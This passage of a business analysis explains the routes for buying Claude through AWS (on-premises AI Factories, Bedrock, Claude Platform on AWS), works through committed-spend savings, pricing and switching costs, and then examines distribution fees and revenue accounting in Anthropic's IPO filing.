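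The claim has limits because customers still have to trust AWS to design the hardware, write the software and sign the updates properly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, looked for an independent review of Zero Operator Access and found none. A bank with a large enough contract could ask AWS to pay for one.

Amazon also says that Bedrock supports Zero Operator Access "during inference", but this may not cover data that AWS keeps after inference, and AWS does keep such data for Fable. A customer that wants to use Fable on its own premises should find out where AWS would store that data and who could access it.

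### Protecting the weights

Anthropic has the opposite worry, that someone at the site could copy Claude's weights and try to remove the model's safeguards. AWS controls both the building and the machines in an ordinary AWS region, but here the customer controls the building.

The barriers that prevent AWS staff from accessing prompts should also prevent the customer's staff from accessing the model weights. Customers can send requests to Claude through Bedrock, but only AWS personnel may operate the underlying systems, so even the customer's administrators cannot log in to the machine that holds the model.

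Mantle adds a check called attestation to the services that handle the weights. As a machine starts, a security chip measures its software and signs the result. Another system can compare that measurement with the approved version's measurement and refuse to trust the machine if they differ. If someone replaced the inference software with a program that copied the weights, the measurement should change.

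AWS's Mantle post does not cover what would happen if someone opened a server and attached equipment to it. Encryption should make a stolen disk useless, but an attack on a running machine is harder to rule out. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements but does not list them in its launch summary. They presumably cover physical access, because Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to allow the arrangement.

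According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' sites for the first time. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since companies are increasingly using open models, whose weights they can download and run on their own hardware. AI Factories let Anthropic compete for those customers without publishing Claude's weights.

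### Who wants it

Amazon named three organisations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for lawyers; and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Wheatley wrote that Akbank "is using" Claude this way for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on, especially since a new AI Factory takes months to install.

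On the AWS page for AI Factories, Forlex mentions Claude and calls the service a "natural next step". Petrobras praises AI Factories for bringing cloud technology into its data centres but does not mention Claude. It may want the machines as much for its own scientific computing as for a language model.

The service also offers OpenAI's models through Bedrock, with inference in the customer's data centre, according to the same page. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported Claude and OpenAI's models as part of the same expansion. Akbank could therefore install one AI Factory and compare Claude with GPT on its own records. It would also have an alternative if one developer raised its prices.

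However, both developers and AWS are American. Cornelißen notes that the US CLOUD Act can give American authorities access to data that a US company controls, even when the data is abroad. It is legally unsettled whether the Act applies to data that AWS says it has no technical means to read. A European ministry would need its lawyers to answer that question before buying.

Having the machines on site does not guarantee that Claude will keep working. AWS and Anthropic decide which models each country gets, and a US government order could remove one, as happened to Fable 5 on Bedrock in June. Cornelißen recommends open models to organisations that need to keep operating if a supplier stops serving them. A bank could use Claude for its daily work and keep an open model on its own hardware as a backup, provided it tests the backup on the same tasks beforehand.

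## How a company with an AWS contract chooses between the routes

Most companies choose between Bedrock, the Claude Platform on AWS and buying directly from Anthropic, because they don't need an isolated region or machines in their own building. Token prices are nearly the same on all three, but the choice can be worth a million dollars to a company that has committed to spending a certain amount with AWS.

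### A promise to spend $5 million

Large AWS customers often get a discount for promising to spend a minimum amount, called their committed spend, over a set period. Redress Compliance, which advises buyers on these contracts, puts the discount at 5 to 20%. A customer that spends less than it promised normally owes AWS the difference.

Suppose an online retailer has committed to spend $5 million on AWS this year but expects to use only $4 million of AWS services. It also wants to spend $1 million on Claude, and none of its data is sensitive enough to rule out any route.

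| | Claude bought directly | Claude bought through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Other AWS services | $4 million | $4 million |
| Claude | $1 million | $1 million |
| Shortfall owed to AWS | $1 million | Nothing |
| Total | $6 million | $5 million |

The retailer has to pay AWS $5 million whatever it does. If it buys Claude through AWS, $1 million of that pays for Claude instead of going to waste, as it would if the retailer bought Claude directly.

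The saving is the smaller of the expected shortfall and the Claude spending that AWS counts. If the retailer expected to use $4.7 million of other services, it would save $300,000. If it expected to use the full $5 million, it would save nothing and pay $6 million by either route.

A discount on Claude is also worth less to a company with a shortfall. With 10% off, the retailer would pay $900,000 for Claude, but would then owe AWS a shortfall of $100,000. It would gain only if it spent that $100,000 on something useful.

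### What AWS counts

The example depends on AWS counting all the Claude spending. AWS tightened its rule for Marketplace purchases on 1 May 2025. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice-president in charge of the Marketplace, told CIO Dive that software now has to run entirely on AWS to count. AWS (2025) marks products that meet this standard with a "Deployed on AWS" badge.

The Claude Platform on AWS has the badge. An eligible purchase counts in full toward a company's AWS commitment, according to the cloud-cost company nOps, but AWS generally limits Marketplace purchases to 25% of that commitment. The retailer's limit is $1.25 million, so its $1 million of Claude spending fits.

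The limit would matter if the retailer used only $3 million of other services and wanted $2 million of Claude. AWS would count $4.25 million, and the retailer would owe another $750,000. Its total would be $5.75 million, still less than the $7 million it would pay if it bought Claude directly. Redress Compliance says customers can negotiate a higher limit of 30 or 35%.

Claude on Bedrock also counts towards AWS commitments, according to CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud costs. It is less clear whether the 25% limit applies there. Anthropic describes Bedrock charges as native to AWS, but AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes the model as a third-party product that AWS bills through the Marketplace. A company that plans to spend more than a quarter of its commitment on Claude should ask AWS whether the limit applies to Bedrock before choosing it to avoid the limit.

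Anthropic promised at launch that spending on the Claude Platform on AWS "fully retires against existing commitments". CloudYali's *Claude Platform on AWS vs Bedrock* pointed out in May that AWS had not repeated the word "fully", and advised buyers to get the percentage that counts in writing. That is still good advice, because the Marketplace listing now states that spending counts toward commitments but gives no percentage, and AWS does not guarantee the accuracy of sellers' product descriptions.

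The retailer should also find out how AWS measures its other spending. With a 10% discount, services listed at $4 million would cost $3.6 million, and AWS could count either figure. Redress Compliance warns that contracts without a clear definition can leave a gap of 5 to 20% between what a customer pays and what AWS counts. The definition could change the retailer's total bill by $400,000, but buying Claude through AWS would save it $1 million either way. Redress Compliance also recommends asking for 30 to 90 days to correct a shortfall, and for the right to carry it forward as credit. The retailer has to negotiate these terms before it signs.

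In Channel Futures' *AWS Marketplace Expands SaaS Solutions, Adds Requirements*, Yanchyshyn said that AWS decides at billing time what counts. If a product stopped qualifying mid-contract, later charges might not count, even if the customer had budgeted for them.

The retailer also cannot fill its shortfall in the last week of the year by buying Claude in advance. Anthropic sells no prepaid credits on the Claude Platform on AWS, so customers pay only for what they have used. To spend $1 million over a year, the retailer would have to use about $83,000 of Claude a month. If it started with three months left, it would need to use about $333,000 a month, and the spending cap on a new organisation could prevent that.

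### The price of Opus 5.5 on each route

Claude Opus 5.5 has the same basic price everywhere. The table gives the price per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Route | Inference anywhere | Inference in a chosen area |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | $4 / $20 | $4.40 / $22, United States only |
| Claude Platform on AWS | $4 / $20 | $4.40 / $22, United States only |
| Amazon Bedrock | $4 / $20 | $4.40 / $22, in the areas that AWS offers |

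CloudZero priced a month of work with 20 million input tokens, 60% of them from the cache, and 3 million output tokens. It cost $94.40 on both AWS services and 10% more, $103.84, with regional routing on Bedrock. Anthropic charges direct customers the same 10% for keeping inference in the United States, although CloudZero calls the Bedrock premium the only case in which Claude costs more on AWS than elsewhere. The premium is larger in GovCloud, where Opus 5 cost 20% more than with global routing in Anthropic's August price list, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

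Work that can wait may be cheaper outside Bedrock. Anthropic halves its token prices for large batches, both when bought directly and through the Claude Platform on AWS. AWS has its own half-price batch service on Bedrock, but not for every model. CloudZero says the service excludes all the newer models, including Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's August price list includes a Bedrock batch price for Opus 5. That list predates Opus 5.5, so a company planning large overnight jobs should check with AWS. If the retailer could submit half of its $1 million of work in batches, it would cut its Claude charge by $250,000.

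Changing the model can affect the bill more than changing the route. According to Anthropic, Claude models from 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier models do. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and Opus 4.6 costs $5, but text that makes a million tokens on Opus 4.6 makes about 1.3 million on Opus 5.5, which cost about $5.20. Opus 5.5 is therefore slightly more expensive for new text, though much cheaper for text it rereads from the cache. The retailer should test its own prompts on both models before it budgets for a 20% saving.

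### Where discounts apply

The discount in an AWS contract does not apply to Claude on any route, according to CloudYali. A company has to negotiate a separate Claude discount, which on AWS is usually a private offer in the Marketplace.

On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic takes the discount off the token charges before converting them into billing units. AWS's *Billing* explains that the price of a unit never changes, so a customer with a discount sees fewer units on its bill. An employee who looks only at the price per unit could easily think the discount was missing.

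A Bedrock discount does not carry over automatically to the Claude Platform on AWS, and Anthropic will not apply a new discount to earlier usage. If a company with 10% off on Bedrock spent $200,000 on the Claude Platform on AWS before accepting a new offer, it would pay $20,000 more than if its Bedrock discount had applied.

### Tracking the spending

Bedrock gives a finance department more detail. Its cost reports separate input, output, cache reads and cache writes for each model, and since April 2026 companies can also divide the spending by the person or program responsible, as CloudYali describes. On the Claude Platform on AWS, all the spending appears as a single line on the AWS bill. The breakdown by model and workspace is in the Claude Console, so the retailer would need a workspace for each department and someone to match the Console's figures to the bill every month.

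CloudYali also reported a limit of one workspace per region in each AWS account, so a company that needed more in the same region would have had to open extra accounts. By July, Anthropic was giving instructions for creating additional workspaces.

Even with Bedrock's detailed billing, a company can get unexpected charges. In April 2026, a reader of The Register ran up $30,141.33 in Claude charges on Bedrock despite having a $100 alert set in AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, a tool that warns of unusual spending. According to The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place*, the tool does not cover Marketplace charges, which include those for Claude. A company should test its alerts with a small amount of real Claude spending before relying on them. Finance staff may also look for these charges in the wrong place, because AWS lists them under the model's developer, not under Amazon Bedrock.

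### A bank, a start-up and a direct customer

The retailer could use either AWS service. The Claude Platform on AWS is the better choice if it wants Anthropic's tools, and Bedrock is better if it wants detailed cost reports or models from several developers. Other companies have less freedom to choose between them, or less reason to buy through AWS.

A bank whose regulator has approved AWS, but not Anthropic, to handle customers' data has to use Bedrock, as AWS advises. If the bank also keeps inference in the United States, Claude usage that costs $1 million at the global price will cost it $1.1 million. With the same commitment and other spending as the retailer, the bank would pay $5.1 million in total. The commitment makes Bedrock cheaper for the bank, but it would have to choose Bedrock even without one.

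A start-up that wants new features on release day should probably buy directly from Anthropic. If it spends $15,000 a month with AWS but hasn't committed to a minimum, it has no shortfall to fill by buying Claude through AWS, and the token price is the same everywhere. Buying directly also gives it fast mode and avoids delays like the four-month wait for scheduled agents on the Claude Platform on AWS.

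The answer could change if the start-up cares more about new models than new tools. For example, AWS announced Opus 5 on Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS at the same time, although a small customer might not get access to every model on Bedrock. A start-up with AWS promotional credits may prefer to buy through AWS, but it should first confirm that the credits cover Claude, since AWS treats Claude as a third-party product.

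The third company already spends $1 million a year on Claude at list price and has a 15% discount from Anthropic, so it pays $850,000. It has also promised AWS $5 million. Whether it should move to the Claude Platform on AWS depends on how much else it uses:

| Other AWS services | Total if it stays direct | Total if it moves and loses the discount | Total if it moves and keeps the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
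| $4 million | $5.85 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $5 million | $5.85 million | $6 million | $5.85 million |

If the company has a shortfall, the move saves $850,000 even if Anthropic offers no discount on AWS. Without a shortfall, the only gain is simpler administration, and the company pays $150,000 more if it loses its discount.

Direct customers can keep their existing code when they move to the new service, which is why Classmethod expected before the launch that they would benefit most. The financial benefit depends on how far a company is short of its AWS spending commitment, and the company can move just enough work to fill that shortfall. For instance, it could move its overnight reports to AWS and leave a program that needs fast mode on the direct service. It should first check whether it has also promised Anthropic a minimum amount.

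### What it costs to switch later

None of these choices is permanent, but some are easier to reverse than others.

| | Direct service to Claude Platform on AWS | Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS | Claude Platform on AWS to Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | New client, address and credentials | New client, address and signing settings | The same changes, plus replacements for missing tools |
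| Model names | No change | Remove Bedrock's prefix | Add Bedrock's prefix |
| Quotas | New limits from Anthropic | Anthropic's limits replace AWS's | AWS's limits replace Anthropic's |
| Organisation | New organisation and workspaces | New organisation and workspaces | No Anthropic organisation needed |
| Stored files | Upload again | None in Anthropic's file storage | Move to the company's own storage |

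Many of these changes are small but easy to miss. For example, the model named "anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5" on Bedrock is "claude-haiku-4-5" on the Claude Platform on AWS. Streamed responses also come in a different format for programs written in AWS's older request formats.

Suppose the retailer has 40 programs that use Claude on Bedrock, and moving each one takes a developer three days at $800 a day. The move would cost $96,000. It would not help the retailer avoid a $1 million shortfall, because its Bedrock spending already counts toward its AWS commitment. The retailer would need another reason to move, such as a tool that Bedrock lacks.

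Leaving the Claude Platform on AWS can be much harder if a company has used its tools heavily. If the retailer relies on an Agent Skill to produce price lists in Excel, its developers would have to build their own replacement on Bedrock, including a safe place to run the code. Even switching AWS regions means creating a new workspace and uploading the files again.

A company can make it easier to switch routes later by sending all its requests through one internal program. Developers can then change the address, credentials and model names in one place. This doesn't help with Skills or managed agents, because moving them takes more than changing these settings.

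### Convenience and dependence

Firms that advise AWS customers mostly agree that buying Claude through AWS is convenient. CloudZero considers purchasing, rather than features, the strongest argument for either AWS service. CloudYali understands why purchasing teams like having one bill and no new supplier to approve, but says many early articles overlooked the loss of cost detail. Both companies sell tools for tracking cloud costs, so they have an interest in describing the bills as confusing, but their descriptions match the documentation from AWS and Anthropic.

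CloudZero expects most large companies to end up with several routes: Bedrock for regulated work, the Claude Platform on AWS for building agents, and a few leftover direct accounts that programmers opened. That seems likely, and a company that already uses two routes has the advantage of being able to move work between them more easily.

A company that builds on Bedrock's Guardrails and Knowledge Bases becomes more dependent on AWS, but it can replace Claude with another developer's model fairly easily. Building on Skills and managed agents instead makes the company more dependent on Anthropic, even if AWS handles the billing.

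Redress Compliance warns that including Claude in an AWS contract can strengthen or weaken a customer's bargaining position. A larger commitment may earn a better discount, but it makes leaving more expensive. If the retailer spends $5 million this year, including $1 million on Claude, AWS may suggest committing to $5 million again. The retailer would then have to keep buying Claude through AWS, find another use for the money or pay the shortfall.

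The retailer could instead commit only the $4 million it expects to spend on other services. Claude would still cost $1 million by any route, and the retailer could move that spending to Anthropic or another cloud without owing AWS for a shortfall. However, it might get a smaller discount on the $4 million. If the larger commitment would have raised that discount by two percentage points, the retailer would give up $80,000 a year to avoid the risk of a $1 million shortfall.

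## What cloud sales bring Anthropic and what they cost

A company with an AWS commitment can save a lot by buying Claude through AWS, even though it pays the same token prices as a direct customer. AWS takes its distribution fee out of money that would otherwise go to Anthropic.

Anthropic had to describe these sales to investors before it could offer them shares. Reuters obtained a confidential draft of the prospectus in September 2026. Anthropic released the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it a week later.

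### Sales through the clouds

Customers who bought through Amazon and Google brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to the Reuters report summarised in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Their share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the public filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

The revenue totals below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The last two columns are those totals multiplied by the cloud share.

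| Period | Total revenue | Cloud share | Sold through clouds | Other sales, mostly direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $2.43 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | $7.82 billion | $8.47 billion |

Cloud sales grew more than 17-fold in 2025, while other sales grew about ninefold. In the first half of 2026 the two grew at nearly the same pace, and the cloud share rose by only one percentage point, to 48%. The earlier shares cover Amazon and Google, but the 48% covers "cloud-provider marketplaces", which could include Microsoft's. If it does, the share sold through Amazon and Google may have stayed the same or fallen.

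None of these figures separates Amazon's sales from Google's. Amazon would have sold $5.2 billion of Claude in the first half of 2026 if it handled two-thirds of the cloud sales, or $2.6 billion if it handled one-third.

The figures are also of little use for judging the Claude Platform on AWS. The 2025 figures predate it, and it was generally available for only 51 of the 181 days in the first half of 2026. Almost all the Amazon sales in the table probably came from Bedrock.

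### What the clouds keep

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of cloud sales. Anthropic records these fees as an operating cost, under "sales, marketing and partnerships".

*Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that fees to channel partners, the companies that help it reach customers, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The whole sales, marketing and partnerships category cost only $120 million in the first half of 2025, so the fees in the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. That is roughly 35 cents per dollar of the $7.82 billion in cloud sales, more than twice the 2025 rate.

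That estimate assumes that nearly all the fees went to cloud companies. Anthropic's channel partners also include consulting firms that set up Claude for other businesses, and Haranas writes mainly about those. But the 2025 figures support the assumption. Fees to all channel partners rose by $341 million that year, to at most $384 million. Amazon and Google received $351 million of that, leaving at most $33 million for all other partners. For 2026, Anthropic committed an initial $100 million to its consulting partners. Subtracting all of that from the fees would still leave 33 cents per dollar.

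Haranas adds that Anthropic's sales and marketing total excludes its spending on cloud providers. This seems to refer to rented machines rather than these fees, because the figure given for that spending is $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's definition of those costs includes the infrastructure for serving customers "through partner channels", so it appears to pay for at least some of the computing behind its cloud sales as well as the fee.

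Anthropic has not explained why the rate rose. One possibility is that cloud companies take a share of the profit on each sale, not of the price. Suppose a cloud company takes 40% of what is left after computing costs. If a $100 sale costs $60 to serve, the fee is $16. If better chips and software cut that cost to $15, the fee rises to $34 under the same contract.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. That works out at about 15% of revenue, down from 88% in the first half of 2025, so a fee based on profit would have risen sharply.

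The only published rate close to this estimate is an unnamed broker's figure of about 40% for the clouds' share, summarised in 中财网's *Anthropic业绩爆发式增长 模型降本加速AI商业化落地* (2026). The broker did not specify whether that meant 40% of sales or of profit. This is weak evidence, but it makes the 35-cent estimate seem less likely to be an artifact of the calculation.

Neither company has published the fee for the Claude Platform on AWS. AWS does less work for it than for Bedrock, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for a lower rate, though AWS could argue that it still brings in the customer and collects the money.

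### Gross and net revenue

The fee also affects how large Anthropic looks. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $16. Anthropic can report the sale in two ways:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Fee listed as a cost | $16 | Nothing |
| Left for Anthropic | $84 | $84 |

Anthropic uses the gross method. OpenAI uses the net method for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Both companies comply with US accounting rules.

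On a net basis, Anthropic's 2025 revenue would fall 8%, from $4.585 billion to about $4.23 billion. Its operating loss would still be just over $8 billion, because revenue and costs would both fall by $351 million.

Under the rules, the revenue a company reports depends on its role in the sale. A principal provides the service and reports the full price, while an agent arranges for another company to provide it and reports only its own share. Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted by Mills, says that which company is the principal also depends on who controls the relationship with the customer.

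By those tests, Anthropic has a very strong case on the Claude Platform on AWS, where it runs the model, sets the request limits and has its own terms with the customer. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model, is responsible for the data and can suspend the customer. Anthropic's case there depends more on its control of prices and its position as the formal seller. An auditor could accept both cases, but the services differ enough for investors to ask about each one.

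Anthropic probably books sales through Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS the same way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes gross accounting for sales through AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, with no exception for Bedrock. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, also found that Anthropic books its cloud-marketplace sales gross in the public filing. The 2025 figures support this. Bedrock was the main way to buy Claude through AWS that year, so the $2.16 billion of cloud sales must include substantial Bedrock revenue, and Anthropic lists the fees on those sales separately as a cost.

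If Anthropic is the principal on Bedrock, Amazon would normally report only its fee as revenue from Claude. This may be why Amazon refers to "customer spending" when it describes Bedrock's growth, although it has not given that reason.

### OpenAI's complaint

In June 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was following established rules as the principal in cloud sales.

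OpenAI's figure would have been far too high for 2025, when the entire difference was $351 million, but it was about right for the first half of 2026. Subtracting $2.7 billion in fees from Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion leaves $13.6 billion, or 17% less.

Calling Anthropic's revenue "inflated" is less accurate, because customers did pay the full amount and Anthropic lists the fees as a cost. Readers could be misled by comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's, or by looking only at OpenAI's net figure, which is less than its customers spend.

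The choice of method actually changes OpenAI's figure more than Anthropic's. Mills reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in October, or $70 billion when OpenAI counted it Anthropic's way for investors. Annualised revenue takes the sales from a short period and assumes they continue for a year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, which can be annualised by multiplying by four. If fees took the same part of revenue as in the first half, the comparison would look like this:

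| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter times four | $68 billion | About $57 billion |
| OpenAI, as reported in October | $70 billion | $50 billion |

On these figures, OpenAI is slightly ahead if both companies report gross revenue, as Anthropic does, though the periods don't match exactly, so the small lead means little. OpenAI would not gain from having both report net revenue, as it does, because Anthropic is ahead on that measure.

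PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reported that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic would probably still be ahead after fees, which reduce its reported $11.56 billion for that quarter to about $9.6 billion. *万亿估值背后的"数字口径游戏"*, 董's account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives OpenAI's expected revenue for the whole of 2026 as about $35 billion. That averages $8.75 billion a quarter, and a growing company would normally earn less than its average in the second quarter.

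Before the public filing, investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures to one method did not have enough information to do so, according to 董. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method was acceptable if a company used it consistently. That standard works for following one company over time, but an investor choosing between two also needs to know how large the fees are.

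Anthropic's margin also depends on how the distribution fees are counted. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by Palazzolo, highlights the 85% in the filing. That figure matches revenue of $16.29 billion less the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, so it leaves out the fees, which were larger than that cost. Counting the fees as part of the cost of each sale would reduce the margin to about 69%, while subtracting them from revenue would give about 82%. Profit or loss is the same in all three cases, but 69% is the best guide to how much of each extra dollar of revenue Anthropic has left for research, staff and other costs.

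### Waiting for the clouds to pay

When a customer buys through AWS, Anthropic waits for AWS to collect the money and pass it on. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025. Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of this, or about $545 million, up from 42% a year earlier.

The clouds handled 47% of revenue but accounted for 60% of the unpaid bills. Subscriptions to the chat assistant could explain most of this gap, rather than slow payment by the clouds. Many direct customers have these subscriptions, which people typically pay for in advance, so they owe nothing. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic"云计算大厂依赖症"* (2026) puts subscription revenue at $789 million in 2025 and usage revenue at about $3.8 billion. If all the cloud sales were for usage, the clouds handled about 57% of usage revenue, which is close to their share of the unpaid bills.

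One dispute could hold up payments from thousands of customers at once. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that a problem with the clouds' collections could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. In the first half of 2026, the clouds handled about $1.3 billion of Claude sales a month. If Amazon and Google both paid a month late, Anthropic would be short by that amount, less fees. It could cover the gap, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

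In return, Anthropic doesn't have to invoice every small company on Bedrock, get approved by each finance department or chase late payments. For a customer that spends $200 a month, the fee may cost Anthropic less than this work would.

### Reach and contact

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic counted its cloud distribution as a strength. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large sales teams and existing contracts, and Anthropic believes that no single organisation could easily match their reach.

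The drawback on Bedrock is that Anthropic learns less about how customers use its model. It can't read their prompts, so if the insurer's summaries keep missing the date of an accident, Anthropic won't find out unless the insurer or AWS reports it. The insurer also usually calls AWS first.

The Claude Platform on AWS gives Anthropic more contact with customers than Bedrock does. If a customer moves there from Bedrock, Anthropic can see which tools the customer uses and offer help when the customer reaches a limit. A customer that moves from Anthropic's direct service keeps most of its contact with Anthropic.

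But when a direct customer moves to AWS, AWS can see when that customer's Claude charges rise or fall. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how they allocate computing power and promote its models. AWS sells competing models to the same customers, so its sales staff could find that information useful.

### New customers and customers who moved

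The fee is worth paying to win a customer that Anthropic would not otherwise have, but it is a loss if the customer would have bought the same amount directly.

Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million a year on the Claude Platform on AWS. Some are new to Claude, and the rest would otherwise have bought it directly from Anthropic at the same price. If serving each company costs Anthropic 15% of its revenue from that company, each new customer adds $850,000 a year before the fee. The rest add nothing extra, but Anthropic pays the fee on their spending too.

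| New companies among the ten | Gain or loss with a 16% fee | Gain or loss with a 35% fee |
|---|---|---|
| One | Loss of $750,000 | Loss of $2.65 million |
| Two | Gain of $100,000 | Loss of $1.8 million |
| Four | Gain of $1.8 million | Loss of $100,000 |
| Five | Gain of $2.65 million | Gain of $750,000 |

At the 2025 rate, Anthropic comes out ahead if two of the ten companies are new. At the estimated rate for the first half of 2026, five must be new. A company that would have left for a competitor also counts as new, because Anthropic would have lost its spending.

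Published figures can't show how many customers moved. Direct sales grew quickly in every period, so cloud sales have not replaced them, but they might have grown faster still without the clouds. The cloud share is not enough to settle it either, because a new customer and a moved one can affect it in the same way:

| What happens | Cloud share | Anthropic's total sales | Distribution fees |
|---|---|---|---|
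| A new company joins the Claude Platform on AWS | Rises | Rise | Rise |
| A direct customer moves to it | Rises | Stay the same | Rise |
| A Bedrock customer moves to it | Stays the same | Stay the same | Depend on the unpublished fee |

Some customers will likely move to the Claude Platform on AWS, since direct customers can put their Claude spending toward a shortfall in their AWS commitments and Bedrock customers can get more of Anthropic's tools.

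Anthropic's growth appears to come more from existing customers than from new ones. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo's account of the amended filing. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's earlier spending, usually a year before, so these customers were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention rate applied to all its customers, those it already had would account for roughly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue.

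That doesn't show which route they used, and customers switching routes could distort the measure. If Anthropic counts organisations, a direct customer that moves to the Claude Platform on AWS would look like one lost customer and one new one, because it has to create a new organisation there. The move would have no effect if Anthropic counts companies.

Anthropic could use records it already has to work out how much sales through AWS add to its total sales. For each company that joined the Claude Platform on AWS, it could compare total spending across all routes in the six months before and after joining. Suppose a company spent $100,000 directly in April 2026, then $90,000 through AWS and $30,000 directly in July. Cloud sales rose by $90,000, but Anthropic's total sales to the company rose by only $20,000. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so Anthropic would also need to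 compare the company with similar ones that stayed on the direct service.

For Bedrock customers, Anthropic would need AWS's help to match accounts belonging to the same company, but it could start with its largest customers. About 250 customers had each brought in $10 million or more over the previous year, according to the amended filing. If Anthropic published how many of them buy through each route and how many have changed route since May, investors would learn much more than they would from a count of everyone who has used Claude on AWS.

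### Competing with its own distributor

Anthropic has a financial reason to keep large customers on its direct service. A direct customer with a 15% discount on a $1 million Claude bill pays Anthropic $850,000. If the customer moved to AWS and kept the discount, Anthropic would receive about $550,000 after a 35% fee. Without the discount, Anthropic would receive $650,000.

Anthropic could therefore offer the company another 10% off to stay and still receive more than it would through AWS. That might work if the company has no shortfall in its AWS commitment. But if it expects a $1 million shortfall, moving to AWS saves it the full $850,000 it now pays, and Anthropic could match that only by charging nothing for Claude.

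Anthropic has also increasingly moved large customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens, according to Kahn. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter. Many other customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

An AWS commitment requires the customer to spend money with AWS, not on Claude specifically, so it doesn't solve that problem for Anthropic. The retailer could move $1 million of spending from Claude to another developer's model on Bedrock and still meet its commitment. If it had instead promised to spend at least $1 million with Anthropic, it would owe that money even if it switched models.

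## Amazon as Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, as EconoTimes reported from the prospectus. That is 22,000 times the size of the retailer's commitment. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, collects a fee when AWS sells Claude, and sells competing models to the same customers.

### The $110 billion minimum

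In April, Amazon described this commitment as "more than $100 billion" over ten years, and the contract fixes the amount. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the minimum "regardless of actual usage" and must pay any shortfall, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. If Anthropic had used only $90 billion of AWS services by April 2036, it would normally owe Amazon another $20 billion. Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

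However, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic pays Amazon and the other cloud companies only as they deliver the computing capacity.

The minimum averages $11 billion a year, or about two months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could afford that alone, but it has also promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Kahn puts its total cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, including those to SpaceXAI and smaller suppliers. Anthropic has to keep sales high to pay for all this capacity, even though many of its customers can cut their usage at short notice. This probably makes it more willing to pay AWS a fee for bringing in buyers.

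The minimum stays the same wherever Anthropic sells Claude. If the retailer bought Claude through Google Cloud, AWS would lose its fee on the sale, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon the $110 billion.

### Where the "up to $20 billion" stands

By the end of June, Amazon had invested the immediate $5 billion announced in April and the first $5 billion of the possible $20 billion, according to the quarterly figures in EconoTimes.

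| Amazon's investment | Amount | Position on 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans convertible into shares, 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion | Invested |
| Shares bought immediately under the April deal | $5 billion | Invested |
| First part of the further $20 billion | $5 billion | Invested |
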